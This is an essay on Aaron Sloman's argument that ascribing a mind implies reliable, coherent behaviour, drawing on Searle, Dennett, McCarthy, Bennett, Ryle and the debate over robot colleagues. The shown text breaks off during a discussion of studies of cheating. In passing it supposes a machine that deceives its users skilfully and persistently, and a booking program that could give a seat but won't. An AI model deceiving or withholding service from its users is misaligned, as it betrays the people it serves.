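# Reliability as a criterion of mentality

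## Sloman's argument and the ideas behind it

Reliability as a criterion of mentality is the idea that when we credit something with a mind, we expect it to keep behaving in certain ways, even in situations nobody prepared it for, and that failing to do so can count against its having a mind. Aaron Sloman, then a philosopher at the University of Sussex, stated the idea briefly in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), published in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (pp. 995–1001). Most of the paper is about how a computer could attach meanings to the symbols it manipulates, which Sloman thinks even simple computers do in a primitive way. In a few paragraphs near the start, he uses reliability to explain why someone who believes that machines can understand should still not take a good performance as proof that a particular machine does.

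An ascription is a statement that a person, an animal or a machine has a mental state, such as a belief, a goal or an understanding of English. People routinely make ascriptions about one another without trouble. Ascriptions to computers were in dispute by 1985, and much of the dispute went back to a test Alan Turing had proposed and John Searle's thought experiment against it.

### Turing's test and the Chinese room

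Turing, one of the first theorists of computing, suggested in 1950 that conversation could settle whether a machine is intelligent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes his proposal, a computer that could pass for a human in a typed exchange should count as intelligent. The judge sees only the replies, so what goes on inside the machine doesn't affect the verdict. This is fair in one respect, since people also judge one another by what they say and do.

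Two years earlier Turing had described a "paper machine", a chess program written in ordinary language so that a person could carry it out by hand. The person need not know how to play chess, or even that the strings of letters and numbers stand for chess moves. Searle later used much the same setup to argue against the claim that computers understand.

The immediate target of Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was a family of programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but a human reader would say he didn't. A program of Schank's type could give the same answer because it held a stored representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Some people concluded that the machine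 literally understood the story, and that the program explained how humans understand stories. Searle named this position strong AI, which holds that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for formulating and testing hypotheses about the mind.

To test strong AI, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. He also has rules in English for matching the symbols purely by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. After some practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, his own language, and he answers those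 equally well. But he understands only the English stories. Searle reasons that a computer running the program would do only what he does with the Chinese symbols, so it understands nothing either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Searle's Chinese room argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run a program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false. The word "any" in the first premise matters a good deal for Sloman.

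Searle accepted that machines can think, because brains think and he considered them machines. But he denied that running a program is ever enough for thought. He held that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, meaning whatever in the brain's physical workings produces mental states. Most early replies disputed whether the man in the room is the right place to look for understanding.

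### Dennett's two stances

Sloman took the remaining piece of his argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had described different ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. Someone who takes the design stance bases the prediction on how the system is built to work.

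Predicting a chess program's moves from its beliefs and desires can give different results from predicting them from its code. An opponent can assume that the program wants to win, knows the position on the board and will pick a good move. This works well and requires no knowledge of the code. Someone who has read the code might know that the program never looks more than six moves ahead. The two people will make the same predictions most of the time. But if a trap lies seven moves away, the opponent will expect the program to avoid it, while the person who has read the code will expect the program to fall into it, even without ever having seen it lose that way.

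According to Sloman, Dennett holds that we are justified in taking the intentional stance towards any machine or organism if doing so makes its behaviour easier to predict or explain. Searle answers that behaviour is not enough, since a suitable program could make a system seem to understand Chinese when it does not. Sloman draws on both. He agrees with Searle that mental concepts do not refer to actual behaviour, and that it matters how the behaviour is produced, because quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. Unlike Searle, he uses this point to ask what we can expect the system to do next.

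### The argument in steps

Sloman wrote the passage as continuous prose and in a different order, but its content comes to this:

1. To ascribe a mind to something is to imply that it will behave coherently and reliably, as friends, enemies, colleagues or goal-achievers do.
2. No finite set of tests that a system has actually passed can establish that it has the powers needed to pass a wider range of possible tests.
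3. Systems can be unreliable in different ways. A system may fail because a human being does its work and gets tired, bored or careless, or it may fail because nothing in it can deal with a case that nobody anticipated.
4. So it is risky to ascribe a mind on the strength of behaviour alone, and the design stance offers a better justification.

Sloman asserts step 1 in a single sentence and does not argue for it. Coherence here means that a system's actions and statements fit with one another and with a single set of beliefs and goals. Reliability means that it continues to behave appropriately over time and across situations, including new ones. Sloman's list includes enemies, so reliability here does not mean trustworthiness, as it does when we call a person reliable in everyday speech. An enemy can be counted on to work against one's interests, and to look for another way when the first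 is blocked. The step concerns steadiness in pursuing some set of goals, whatever those goals are, so a machine that deceived its users with skill and persistence would satisfy it as well as a loyal one.

Tests of Turing's kind run into difficulty at step 2. Sloman's example is a huge lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with a ready-made output, written by a programmer with enough foresight to have guessed all the questions. Such a table could pass the test and then "produce nasty surprises later". Sloman explains the problem using counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would have happened had things gone differently. If the examiner had asked about a burnt omelette instead of a burnt hamburger, a person who understood the story would have coped. Indefinitely many statements like this are true of people and false of the table. A record of passed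 tests covers only what did happen, so it leaves almost all of these statements untested.

As it stands, step 2 applies to people as much as to machines, since nobody has tested a friend in every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to Searle, known as the other minds reply, which holds that if good behaviour does not justify ascribing understanding to the room, similar behaviour should not justify ascribing it to human beings. Sloman is better placed than Searle to answer this, because he can say we already know that other people are put together much as we are. That is crude knowledge of design, but it is more than the examiner has about an unknown program. The passage does not state this answer explicitly, but the answer is consistent with it.

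Step 3 distinguishes between two kinds of failure. In a version of Searle's room where a speeded-up human being carries out millions of steps, tiredness, boredom, "cussedness, and mere slips could easily interfere". Sloman says the lookup table is unreliable "in a deeper way", since we cannot rely on it to deal with the unanticipated. He adds that the same is true to a lesser degree of programs less rigid than a table, and he found it painfully evident in the AI programs of his day. Strictly, the conclusion in step 4 doesn't depend on this distinction. If ascriptions of mentality imply reliability and tests cannot establish it, then tests alone are a weak basis for those ascriptions, whatever kinds of failure occur. But the distinction matters when applying the conclusion, because without it every mistake would look like evidence against a mind, including mistakes a translator makes when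 sleepy.

Sloman's wording of step 4 leaves room for behaviour to count as weaker evidence. He calls the intentional stance "potentially risky" when it rests on behaviour alone, and says that the design stance gives a better justification. The step also depends on an unstated premise, that knowing a system's design can support claims about untested cases. This is plainly true in simple instances. Anyone who can follow a short program for sorting names alphabetically can know that it will sort a list it has never been given. For a system as complicated as a brain, or as a program that answered questions the way a person does, the premise needs more defence than Sloman gives it in this passage.

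Sloman also leaves open how minds and reliability are linked, and his wording gives some support to three readings. He writes that we would be unwise to rely on the table in future merely because it has worked so far, which supports a practical reading, on which the link concerns what to depend on. When he asks for a better justification of our ascriptions, reliability looks like evidence of a mind, which supports an evidential reading. And when he says that ascriptions "imply" reliable behaviour, and that mental concepts refer to something other than actual behaviour, he comes close to a constitutive reading, on which being reliable is part of having a mind. The readings differ on a lookup table that happens never to be asked an unexpected question. On the practical reading, relying on it was unwise, even though it worked. On the evidential reading, its good answers were weak grounds for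 ascribing understanding, and would have been weak grounds even if the system had understood. Only the constitutive reading implies that the table never understood anything, even while it was answering correctly.

### Two versions of strong AI

Sloman also disagreed with Searle about which thesis the Chinese room refutes. In the 1985 paper, Sloman says that Searle attacks the "extreme and implausible thesis" that any instantiation of a suitable program would understand. An instantiation is an actual process of carrying out the program, whether by a silicon chip or by a man with a rulebook.

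He returned to this in 1986, in a paper devoted to Searle's attack. There he maintains that Searle and the people who published replies to him had all failed to separate two versions of strong AI. According to the stronger version, the mere occurrence of certain patterns of process is enough for mental states to occur. The weaker version adds a condition on where the patterns come from: something must produce them in the right sort of way. Sloman's labels for these are "strong strong AI" and "weak strong AI", and he thinks that Searle attacks the first while most of Searle's opponents defend the second. (Chrisley, in *Weak Strong AI*, uses that phrase for something else, the claim that there are at least some cases of understanding within a computer's reach.)

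To take an invented example, suppose that wind blows scraps of paper about a yard, and that for one minute the scraps happen to pass through exactly the arrangements that a program for Chinese would pass through. The stronger version implies that there was understanding in the yard for that minute, while someone who holds the weaker version can deny this because wind is not the right sort of producer. Nobody could count on the next gust to continue the pattern, and Sloman does connect the versions of strong AI with different kinds of reliability in mechanisms and programs. The 1986 distinction is therefore related to the reliability argument. If it matters how a process is produced, one reason may be that only some ways of producing it would keep it going.

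It is harder to say whether Searle attacks only the stronger version, partly because his definitions vary, as Hauser points out in *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997). The 1980 definition refers to an appropriately programmed computer, which is a particular kind of machine, so one could read it as the weaker version. A later definition fits Sloman's reading better. In *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), the computer scientist John McCarthy quotes Searle as defining strong AI as the view that it is sufficient for mental states that a system "implement the right sort of program with right inputs and outputs". This doesn't restrict how the system implements the program, unless the word "implement" already contains a restriction. The premise about "any" computing system in the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary is equally unrestricted.

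The distinction would probably not have troubled Searle much. He says that when the computer is something other than himself, it still has nothing more than he has when he understands nothing. A defender of the weaker version has to say what more the computer has. Sloman's remarks on the tired operator suggest part of an answer, since a machine that carries out the steps without needing a person's patience produces them differently. Sloman even takes the operator's frailty to support Searle's claim that mentality needs machinery with the right causal powers, though he rejects what Searle infers from that claim. But the distinction alone does not show that a machine that matches squiggles reliably does anything more than match squiggles.

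By 1992 Sloman had distinguished eight versions. In *The emperor's real mind* (1992), his review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, he says that some of the ambiguity comes from different requirements on how a program must relate to behaviour. He thinks the excessively strong versions that Penrose and Searle attack are not worth attacking or defending, and says that the weaker ones remain problematic.

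### Understanding as a cluster

Sloman thought there was no boundary between things that understand and things that do not. In the 1985 paper he treats the ordinary word "understanding" as the name of a complex cluster of capacities, and different people, animals and machines have different subsets of them. He says that asking which capacities are necessary for real understanding assumes the everyday word is more precise than it is. So he offers prototypical conditions, which are features typical of clear cases, such as being able to combine symbols according to rules or to notice and correct errors in stored information. An ordinary computer has several of these features even without an AI program, while a filing cabinet has none.

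Searle had already answered critics who told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds. He agreed that it does, but said that clear cases were all he needed. He understands English fully, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all. A car and an adding machine understand nothing, and people are speaking metaphorically when they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. On his view, a programmed computer understands no more than the car does. Sloman disputes that the computer is a clear case of no understanding, though he does not dispute that there are clear cases. Symbols in a computer direct its activities to particular locations in its memory, and he takes this causal relation to be a primitive sort of meaning that the machine itself attaches to them, however people interpret them. Much therefore depends on whether this relation is a small amount of what people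 have when they understand a story, or something different with the same name. Calling understanding a cluster does not decide that, since one still has to say what belongs in the cluster.

On the cluster view, reliability can count towards an ascription of mentality, and its absence against one, without settling the question by itself. A strict definition, by contrast, lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so a single counterexample refutes it. A surgeon who garbles a sentence after a night on call would be enough to show that reliability isn't necessary, and a thermostat that never fails would show that it isn't sufficient. Neither case does much harm to the cluster view. Sloman also writes that a machine "must satisfy the design requirements for understanding", which fits awkwardly with this view. The best way to reconcile the two is to read the "must" as a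 demand on whoever makes the ascription, who needs grounds for expecting more than the behaviour already seen. Sloman's conclusion supports this reading, since he asks there for a reliable basis for assuming that machines can display understanding in an open-ended range of situations.

A criterion that no single case can refute may rule nothing out. Someone determined to ascribe a mind to a favourite program could dismiss each failure as an exception. To be useful, the criterion has to specify which failures count and how much.

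Sloman is more interested in differences in what systems can do than in whether a machine that resembles us in every describable way *really* understands. He regards arguing about the latter as arguing over a definition. When the same question is asked about consciousness or pain, he thinks it is fundamentally ethical and calls for a practical decision about how to treat the machine. A machine with no desires or preferences could understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant", but nobody could entrust it with managing a large company or a battle force, or with minding children. How much reliability we imply by ascribing understanding to a machine would then depend on the role we give it.

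## Why calling something a friend or a colleague implies reliability

The first step of Sloman's argument, that ascriptions of mentality imply coherent and reliable behaviour, is plausible only if it concerns a basic sort of reliability that even unreliable friends and colleagues have. Nobody concludes that a colleague has no mind because he misses every deadline. He still finds the building each morning, replies in the language of the question, and gives excuses that fit what he has failed to do. If he lost these abilities too, we would treat it as a medical problem rather than a bad attitude. How much more reliability we expect of someone depends on their role.

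### What each role leads us to expect

Goal-achiever is the least demanding of Sloman's four roles. If we call something a goal-achiever, we expect it to keep its goal and change its means when circumstances change. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, gives an example from his own house, where the upstairs had become too hot. He says a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve had jammed. The household switched everything off until the whole house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. The heating system was physically capable of doing the same, but it could not detect that the valve had failed to close, so it could not try anything else.

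We can still call such a system a goal-achiever within limits. *Instrumental Robots*, a paper on who is responsible for what AI systems do, reports the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that current AI has "supervised agency". It pursues a goal based on representations and according to rules, at least within certain limited domains, while some authority can stop it or take over. We would expect such an agent to be reliable only inside its domain, since someone else is there to handle the rest.

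The word "colleague" less obviously implies reliability. Betzler and Löschke (2021) hold in *Collegial Relationships* that two people typically count as colleagues if they share any two of three things: the content of their work, their institution and their level of responsibility. A hopeless colleague meets this definition as well as a good one. We expect colleagues to be reliable because of the beliefs and goals we ascribe to them while working with them.

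Suppose a client moves a report's deadline from Friday to Wednesday, and we say that our colleague Ana knows this. We expect her to write the main chapter first and leave the appendix, though with two more days she would have done them in order. If the printer asks when the files will arrive, we expect her to give the new date. Then on Monday the person who was going to check the figures falls ill and says he will be back on Thursday. Nobody has told Ana what to do. She might find someone else, ask the client for more time, or send the figures with a warning that they are unchecked. We can't say which she will do, but if she simply waits for Thursday, we will want an explanation.

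Perhaps she has forgotten, or secretly wants the project to fail, or thinks the client never reads anything before the weekend. Each explanation makes sense of her waiting by changing what we ascribe to her. But suppose none of them fits, and she says "Wednesday" whenever someone asks but never otherwise acts on it. Then it would be more accurate to say that she can recite the new date than that she knows the deadline moved. A calendar program would be in much the same position if it displayed the new date but kept scheduling by the old one.

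A friend who knew about Ana's deadline might move Tuesday's dinner to another night without being asked. An enemy with the same knowledge might phone her on Tuesday with a long, pointless query, and turn up at her office if she didn't answer. They have the same belief and opposite goals, and we expect each of them to apply the belief to new situations. The enemy might also tell Ana that the deadline is still Friday. The enemy knows this is false, but the statement is coherent in Sloman's sense because it fits what the enemy believes and wants.

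Hostility depends on reliability as much as help does. McCarthy imagines robots living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The robots know all the rules, but they can't predict one another by simulation, because simulating their world takes longer than the world takes to run. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot will have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others, and assume that "they will act in ways that they believe will achieve their goals". He means this to apply to rivals and partners alike. He also asks when we could legitimately say that a reservation program knows I want a seat to Boston and can give me one, but won't. To say "won't" instead of "can't", we have to suppose that the program would have acted differently if its goals had been different.

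In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Step 1 concerns only reliance. We trust friends as well as rely on them, so the word "friend" implies reliability and a good deal more.

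### Why an ascription covers more than one occasion

Ana's case depends on combining what she believes with what she wants. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, considers what behaviour entitles us to ascribe beliefs and desires to animals. He starts from the point that neither beliefs nor desires explain anything without the other. An animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants, so its behaviour shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa.

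This leaves a lot of freedom to whoever ascribes the beliefs and desires. If an animal screams when an eagle appears, someone could propose that it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will kill the eagle. Bennett says that we need a principled reason for rejecting such absurdities, and he offers two constraints. First, an animal's beliefs have to be connected to what it can sense in its surroundings. Second, its basic desires have to stay fairly constant, except where we can see why they have changed, as when a hungry animal has just eaten. If its desires changed rapidly with no outward sign, its behaviour would be unpredictable and therefore impossible to explain. Bennett thinks that evolution has left no such animals.

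This gives us an argument for step 1 that Sloman did not supply. Bennett says that if we have seen only one episode, we can interpret it only by guessing what would happen on other occasions. An animal that cries out whenever a dark patch crosses a clear sky may simply have a fixed response to dark patches, or it may think there is a predator nearby and want its group to be safe. To decide between these, we have to vary the circumstances. Suppose the animal gives the same cry in response to dozens of different sights, sounds and smells that have only one thing in common, which is that each is evidence of a predator. Then the belief that a predator is nearby unites the episodes in a way that no list of triggers does. Ana's answer to the printer is a single episode, so we can't tell from it alone whether Ana knows the answer or is reciting it.

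*The Concept of Mind* (1949), by Gilbert Ryle, contains the best-known account of how mental words reach beyond a single occasion. Ryle held that when we say someone knows or wants something, we are usually ascribing a disposition, a tendency to do certain things in certain circumstances. Brittleness in glass is a simple disposition, because there is little more to it than shattering when struck. Ryle called most mental dispositions many-track, meaning that they show themselves in indefinitely many ways that need not look alike. His example was the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, whose particular pride Jane Austen could convey only by showing what she did, said, thought and felt in a great many situations. He also compared statements about dispositions to season tickets, because they allow repeated inferences as a rail pass allows repeated journeys. On this account, anyone who says that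 Ana knows the deadline moved is already committed to a view about what she would do if a colleague fell ill, even if they never thought about illness.

Ryle's account needs a qualification. One mental state can keep another from showing, so no belief comes with a fixed list of behaviour. In McCarthy's example, he may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. Similarly, "If someone asks Ana for the date, she will say Wednesday" is true only if she has no reason to hide it. Our expectations come from a whole set of ascriptions, so when an expectation fails, we have some choice about which ascription to give up. That choice must have limits, or we could excuse every failure by inventing a new desire, as with the animal that wanted to eat the eagle.

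McCarthy also argues that even a person who has a program's complete listing, and could in principle work out its behaviour by simulation, has reasons to ascribe beliefs to it. One reason is that the ascription may support general claims about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations would yield. Together with Sloman's point about finite sets of tests, this explains why ascriptions are both useful and risky, because they cover untested cases and so tests cannot establish them.

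### Whether the pattern has to be rational

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett went further and held that ascribing beliefs requires finding a largely rational pattern. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson considered how we could understand a speaker whose language we do not know. We have only her utterances and the circumstances in which she makes them, and we cannot work out what her sentences mean without knowing what she believes, or the reverse. Davidson thought we have to start by assuming that her beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true by our own standards. If no interpretation makes them so, we have no reason to count her as having beliefs or as saying anything. On this view, rationality is a condition of having beliefs rather than something we happen to discover about believers.

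Dennett builds the same assumption into the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981) he wrote that a believer just is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from this stance. This is very close to step 1, and it also makes clear that only some kinds of predictability count. Anyone who knows that McCarthy's valve has jammed can predict that the upstairs will stay hot, but that prediction comes from facts about the plumbing, not from assuming that the system will do what achieves its goal.

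McCarthy spells out what a good ascription to a machine would look like. He writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He does not define B directly. Instead he lists conditions for judging any proposed B, which is why he calls the definition "second order":

- The machine's beliefs should include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs.
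- They should change in a reasonable way as the state changes, and not too fast.
- They should be as consistent as possible.
- If some of the beliefs express goals, the machine should do what it believes will achieve them.
- If it makes assertions, these should be among its beliefs, unless we are also ascribing a goal that involves lying.
- An ascription with fewer beliefs is better, as long as it accounts for the same behaviour and internal changes. This ensures that stones get none.

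Nearly everything here is a matter of degree. McCarthy applies the conditions to a whole set of beliefs at once, and compares ascribing them to solving a cryptogram. A solver never proves that a solution is the only one, but almost never finds two unless the message is very short. By this comparison, a single conversation with Ana might fit more than one set of beliefs, but a year of working with her almost never would.

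McCarthy's conditions are also easy to meet in a small domain. He maintains, partly to provoke, that a simple thermostat has three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal. The thermostat meets the conditions that apply to it very well, although he admits that describing it this way has only modest benefits. He even wants to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after its wires to the furnace have been cut, because saying so could help the person repairing it. So a system can be reliable without having much of a mind, and on McCarthy's account it can stop doing its job without losing the beliefs we ascribed to it.

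In *Folk Psychology*, the philosopher Adam Morton rejects the claim that our everyday understanding of people assumes they are rational. He suggests that we have a core theory, mostly in place by age four, that people have states representing how things are, states representing how they want things to be, and some way of getting from these to action. The theory doesn't specify how people reason, so under it they are as likely to use wishful thinking as a syllogism.

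If Morton is right, step 1 needs a weaker premise than Davidson's. A colleague who always believes that deadlines are later than they are is irrational, but his friends learn to predict him quite well from what he hopes. An ascription implies a pattern that connects beliefs, desires and actions, and rational patterns are only the most familiar kind. This leaves open how far a pattern can break down before there is no mind left.

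Morton also explains why this bare theory would be of little use alone. Suppose a woman wants a small coffee and has enough coins for a machine that sells only large ones. She could buy a large one and drink half, buy one and sell half, or wait for someone else to buy one and offer to pay for half. All of these make sense given her beliefs and desires. We narrow them down by expecting others to reason as we would, then adjusting for what we know about them. A system could therefore behave consistently and still look unreliable to us if it regularly chose options that would not have occurred to us. Our impression of reliability depends partly on how similar a system's reasoning is to ours, and we should allow for that before we count an odd choice against a machine.

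### How people make themselves predictable

Victoria McGeer argues in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007) that people help make one another reliable, because ascribing beliefs and intentions to people is also a way of regulating them. Children learn what someone who believes or promises something is supposed to do next. Adults hold themselves to these norms, and they hold one another to them with reminders, complaints and demands for an explanation. If Ana says the files will be ready on Wednesday, she gives her colleagues a prediction and a reason to object if she is late, and she may work through Tuesday evening to make the prediction true. Morton touches on a similar idea when he asks how much of what we ascribe to people is literally true, and how much belongs to a "social web of mutual ascriptions" that adults cannot easily act against. He says philosophers and psychologists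 have paid little attention to this question.

On McGeer's view, the word "expect" has two meanings in step 1. We expect *that* Ana will act on the new deadline, as we expect that it will rain, and we also expect it *of* her. If it doesn't rain, only the forecast was wrong, but if Ana doesn't act, she has done something wrong and can respond by apologizing, explaining or doing better next time. So a reliable system might only keep producing the right behaviour, or it might also notice when it has departed from what it said and correct this. The label "colleague" fits the second system more comfortably, because a colleague who never erred but couldn't understand a complaint would be strange.

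However, social regulation cannot be the source of all reliability. Bennett's animals have fairly constant desires even though nobody has held them to any standard, and an enemy may do everything possible to be unpredictable to us. McGeer's account applies best to adults who share a language and have to get along.

### The debate about robot friends and colleagues

Philosophers have since asked whether a robot could fill two of Sloman's roles. In step 1, Sloman argues from having a mind to being reliable. The later debate mostly runs in the opposite direction, with defenders of robot friends starting from consistent behaviour and asking whether it is enough for friendship.

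Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, argues that consistent behavior can be enough even for virtue friendship, which is more demanding than Aristotle's other two kinds, friendships based on usefulness and on pleasure. According to *Are friends electric?*, a paper on the benefits and risks of human-robot relationships, Danaher takes virtue friendship to rest on mutual good will, mutual admiration and shared values. Critics reply that a robot could only fake these. Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, report Danaher's answer that we have nothing more to go on with human friends. He holds that when we say we have a mutual and authentic relationship with people, we mean only that they "engage in certain consistent performances" which suggest shared values.

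Nyholm and Smids (2020) argue more modestly, in *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, that robots can meet many of the usual criteria for being a good colleague at the level of behaviour. They think this is easier than being a good friend or romantic partner, because we care more about the inner lives of friends and lovers than about those of colleagues. This seems right about a lot of working life. Someone who needs a parcel from the warehouse may not mind whether the colleague who fetches it enjoys the work.

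The ethicist Pär Segerdahl (2020), commenting on their paper, grants that employers may want "cooperative", "pleasant" and "reliable" robots, just as they sometimes recruit people for a pleasant surface. He worries that such surfaces will become so common that we forget the quotation marks around these words. Bieber and Unruh argue more systematically that robots fall short as colleagues too. Solidarity, for example, involves temporarily putting one's own interests aside, and an artificial colleague has none to put aside, since its designers or operators set its overarching goals. It cannot decide to quit or change career. It can offer helpful feedback, but it cannot give the recognition that comes from having found the work hard oneself. Bieber and Unruh are more hopeful about shared achievement, since a machine's help may make larger projects possible.

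Sloman had already considered the point about goals in 1985. He agreed that information matters to a machine only if the machine has its own desires and preferences, which he thought would require components that generate motives. But he thought that a machine forming its desires and plans through experience, perhaps over many years, would undermine the claim that it could have only the desires of its programmer or user. Bieber and Unruh discuss future systems with robust autonomy and inner lives, but doubt that they would be full colleagues because their lives would be too different from ours. For example, they might detect radiation or occupy several bodies at once. These differences may be a good reason to prefer human company at work, but they don't justify denying that such systems would have minds.

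Bieber and Unruh point out, against Danaher, how upset we would be to learn that our friends were actors, as in the film *The Truman Show*, even if they had played their parts perfectly. The example shows that consistent performance is not enough for friendship, but not that something without a mind could perform consistently, because actors have minds. They just have different goals from the ones we ascribed to them. An actor who plays a friend is also reliable only while the job lasts, and would behave quite differently if the producers stopped paying. A defender of Danaher could insist that "consistent" performance includes how someone would behave in such cases, so the actors would fail his test. Bieber and Unruh would still object that a system could pass even this stricter test while only simulating concern, but that objection does not dispute the system's reliability.

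People also give machines these roles without thinking that the machines have minds. The magazine Sapiens describes a funeral that American soldiers held for Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot destroyed by a roadside bomb. They fired a 21-gun salute, and in 2013 troops decorated the robot with a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. Boomer had helped protect thousands of soldiers, but human operators controlled it remotely. In a doctoral thesis on friendship with robots, Ruby Jean Hornsby distinguishes people who believe, in a certain way, that a robot is their friend, whom she considers delusional, from people who only imagine it and are playing a kind of game. We can't tell from the funeral alone which description fits the soldiers. It does show that people can use the word "comrade" to express gratitude without expressing any of the expectations in step 1. Step 1 is true only of people who use role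 names to ascribe beliefs and goals.

Ryland (2021) proposes in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* that friendship comes in degrees, so some degree of friendship with social robots is already possible in theory. Nyholm has since made a similar claim about colleagues, adding that the degree may be very limited. This fits Sloman's view of understanding as a cluster. But we still have to say which feature a robot has to some degree, because it could be very steady and have no concern at all.

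### From "unwise to rely on it" to "it has no mind"

Sloman warns that we would be unwise to rely on the lookup table. This supports only the practical reading of step 1 and does not show that the table has no mind. A stranger and a four-year-old both have minds, but it would be unwise to rely on the stranger to look after one's savings or on the four-year-old to look after a baby.

We can't infer that something has no mind from the fact that it is unwise to rely on it, because whether reliance is wise depends on facts about the person relying on it, such as what they have at stake and what they know. I might let an untested program suggest a restaurant but not a dose of medicine. Or suppose Ana has read the code of a translation program and her manager has not. It may be wise for Ana to rely on the program in a new case but unwise for her manager. If "unwise to rely on it" entailed "it has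 no mind", the same program would both have a mind and lack one.

Two further premises would complete the argument. The first is that the system lacks the capacity to behave coherently in new situations. We can grant this for the lookup table because we know how it works, but usually not for an unfamiliar program, where our ignorance justifies only suspending judgement. The second premise is that nothing has a mind unless it has that capacity. This is the constitutive reading, and most of the dispute is about whether it is true.

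Ryle, Davidson and Dennett all give some support to the constitutive reading, because on their accounts having a belief is just fitting a pattern that extends to new cases. Bennett leaves the matter open. He distinguishes the view that behaviour is evidence of an inner state from the view that behaving in a certain way simply is having beliefs and desires. He imagines finding that an animal's brain contains thousands of different but interrelated mechanisms, each handling a different input-output pair, with no single item responsible for the whole pattern. Asked whether we would still ascribe the belief, he is sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?". The animal is much like the lookup table, except that Bennett supposes it shows the whole pattern of behaviour that led us to ascribe the belief. So someone could accept the constitutive reading, deny that the table has a mind because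 it fails in new cases, and still ascribe beliefs to Bennett's animal.

The evidential reading requires less. On this reading, a failure is evidence against a mind to the extent that it is more likely in a system without one than in a system with one. Suppose the odds of a mind start even, and a certain failure would occur in nine out of ten systems without a mind and one out of ten with one. Observing the failure makes the odds nine to one against a mind. If the failure is equally common in both, as a typing error might be, the odds do not change. A single failure settles the question only if systems with minds never fail in that way, and it is hard to think of such a failure.

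The readings are easy to confuse. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposes that an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and also to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. He regards these two statements as essentially equivalent. He adds that robust adaptation suggests that the system has an internal causal model of the world, which makes it more plausible to ascribe beliefs to it. The first statement is close to the practical reading, and the second makes reliability part of what agency is. In the added remark, he treats reliability as evidence of an internal model. But describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals can be useful even if the system does not adapt robustly. It is useful to say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, for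 example, and accepting that description for its usefulness does not imply that the program can do anything but play chess, which it can't.

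## How much incoherence a mind can show

People plainly have minds, so a coherence requirement is too strong if ordinary people fail it. Since the 1920s, psychologists have measured how consistently people behave, and by the 1960s they had found so little consistency that some doubted character traits exist. Philosophers have added harder cases, including delusions and flat contradictions, to argue that Davidson and Dennett require too much rationality. This evidence is compatible with a coherence requirement, but only one much weaker than step 1 seems to state.

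### Honest in one situation, dishonest in another

For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren the chance to cheat, lie or steal with apparently no risk of getting caught. In one test the children marked their own answers from a key, after the researchers had secretly recorded what each child first wrote. In another the children did a task with their eyes shut, and anyone who did too well must have peeped. The correlation between different kinds of test averaged only a little over .2, on a scale where 0 means a child's rank on one test is no help in predicting the child's rank on another and 1 means it predicts it exactly. Hartshorne and May concluded that children have no general trait of honesty, only habits for particular situations. However, *The Social-Cognitive Approach*, a textbook section on personality, points out that cheating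 on one test predicted cheating on a later test fairly well when the situation was similar.

Theodore Newcomb also found little consistency in extraversion among boys at a summer camp. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes how he gathered daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations, including how much of the time each boy talked at meals. The average correlation across situations was about .14. Mischel had reviewed four decades of such findings in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that correlations between behaviour in different situations rarely rose above .3. Most personality psychologists took the book as an attack on their field, but Mischel says his point was that they had looked for consistency in the wrong place.

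More recent work on cheating has similar results. In *How often do you cheat?*, 63 people did three tasks in which they could overstate their performance. Eight never cheated, 28 cheated in one task, 17 in two and 10 in all three. If each person had tossed a coin to decide whether to cheat in each task, we would expect about 8, 24, 24 and 8. The actual counts give little sign of a division into honest and dishonest people. The paper concludes from a separate analysis that how much people cheated was stable across the tasks, which may be right.

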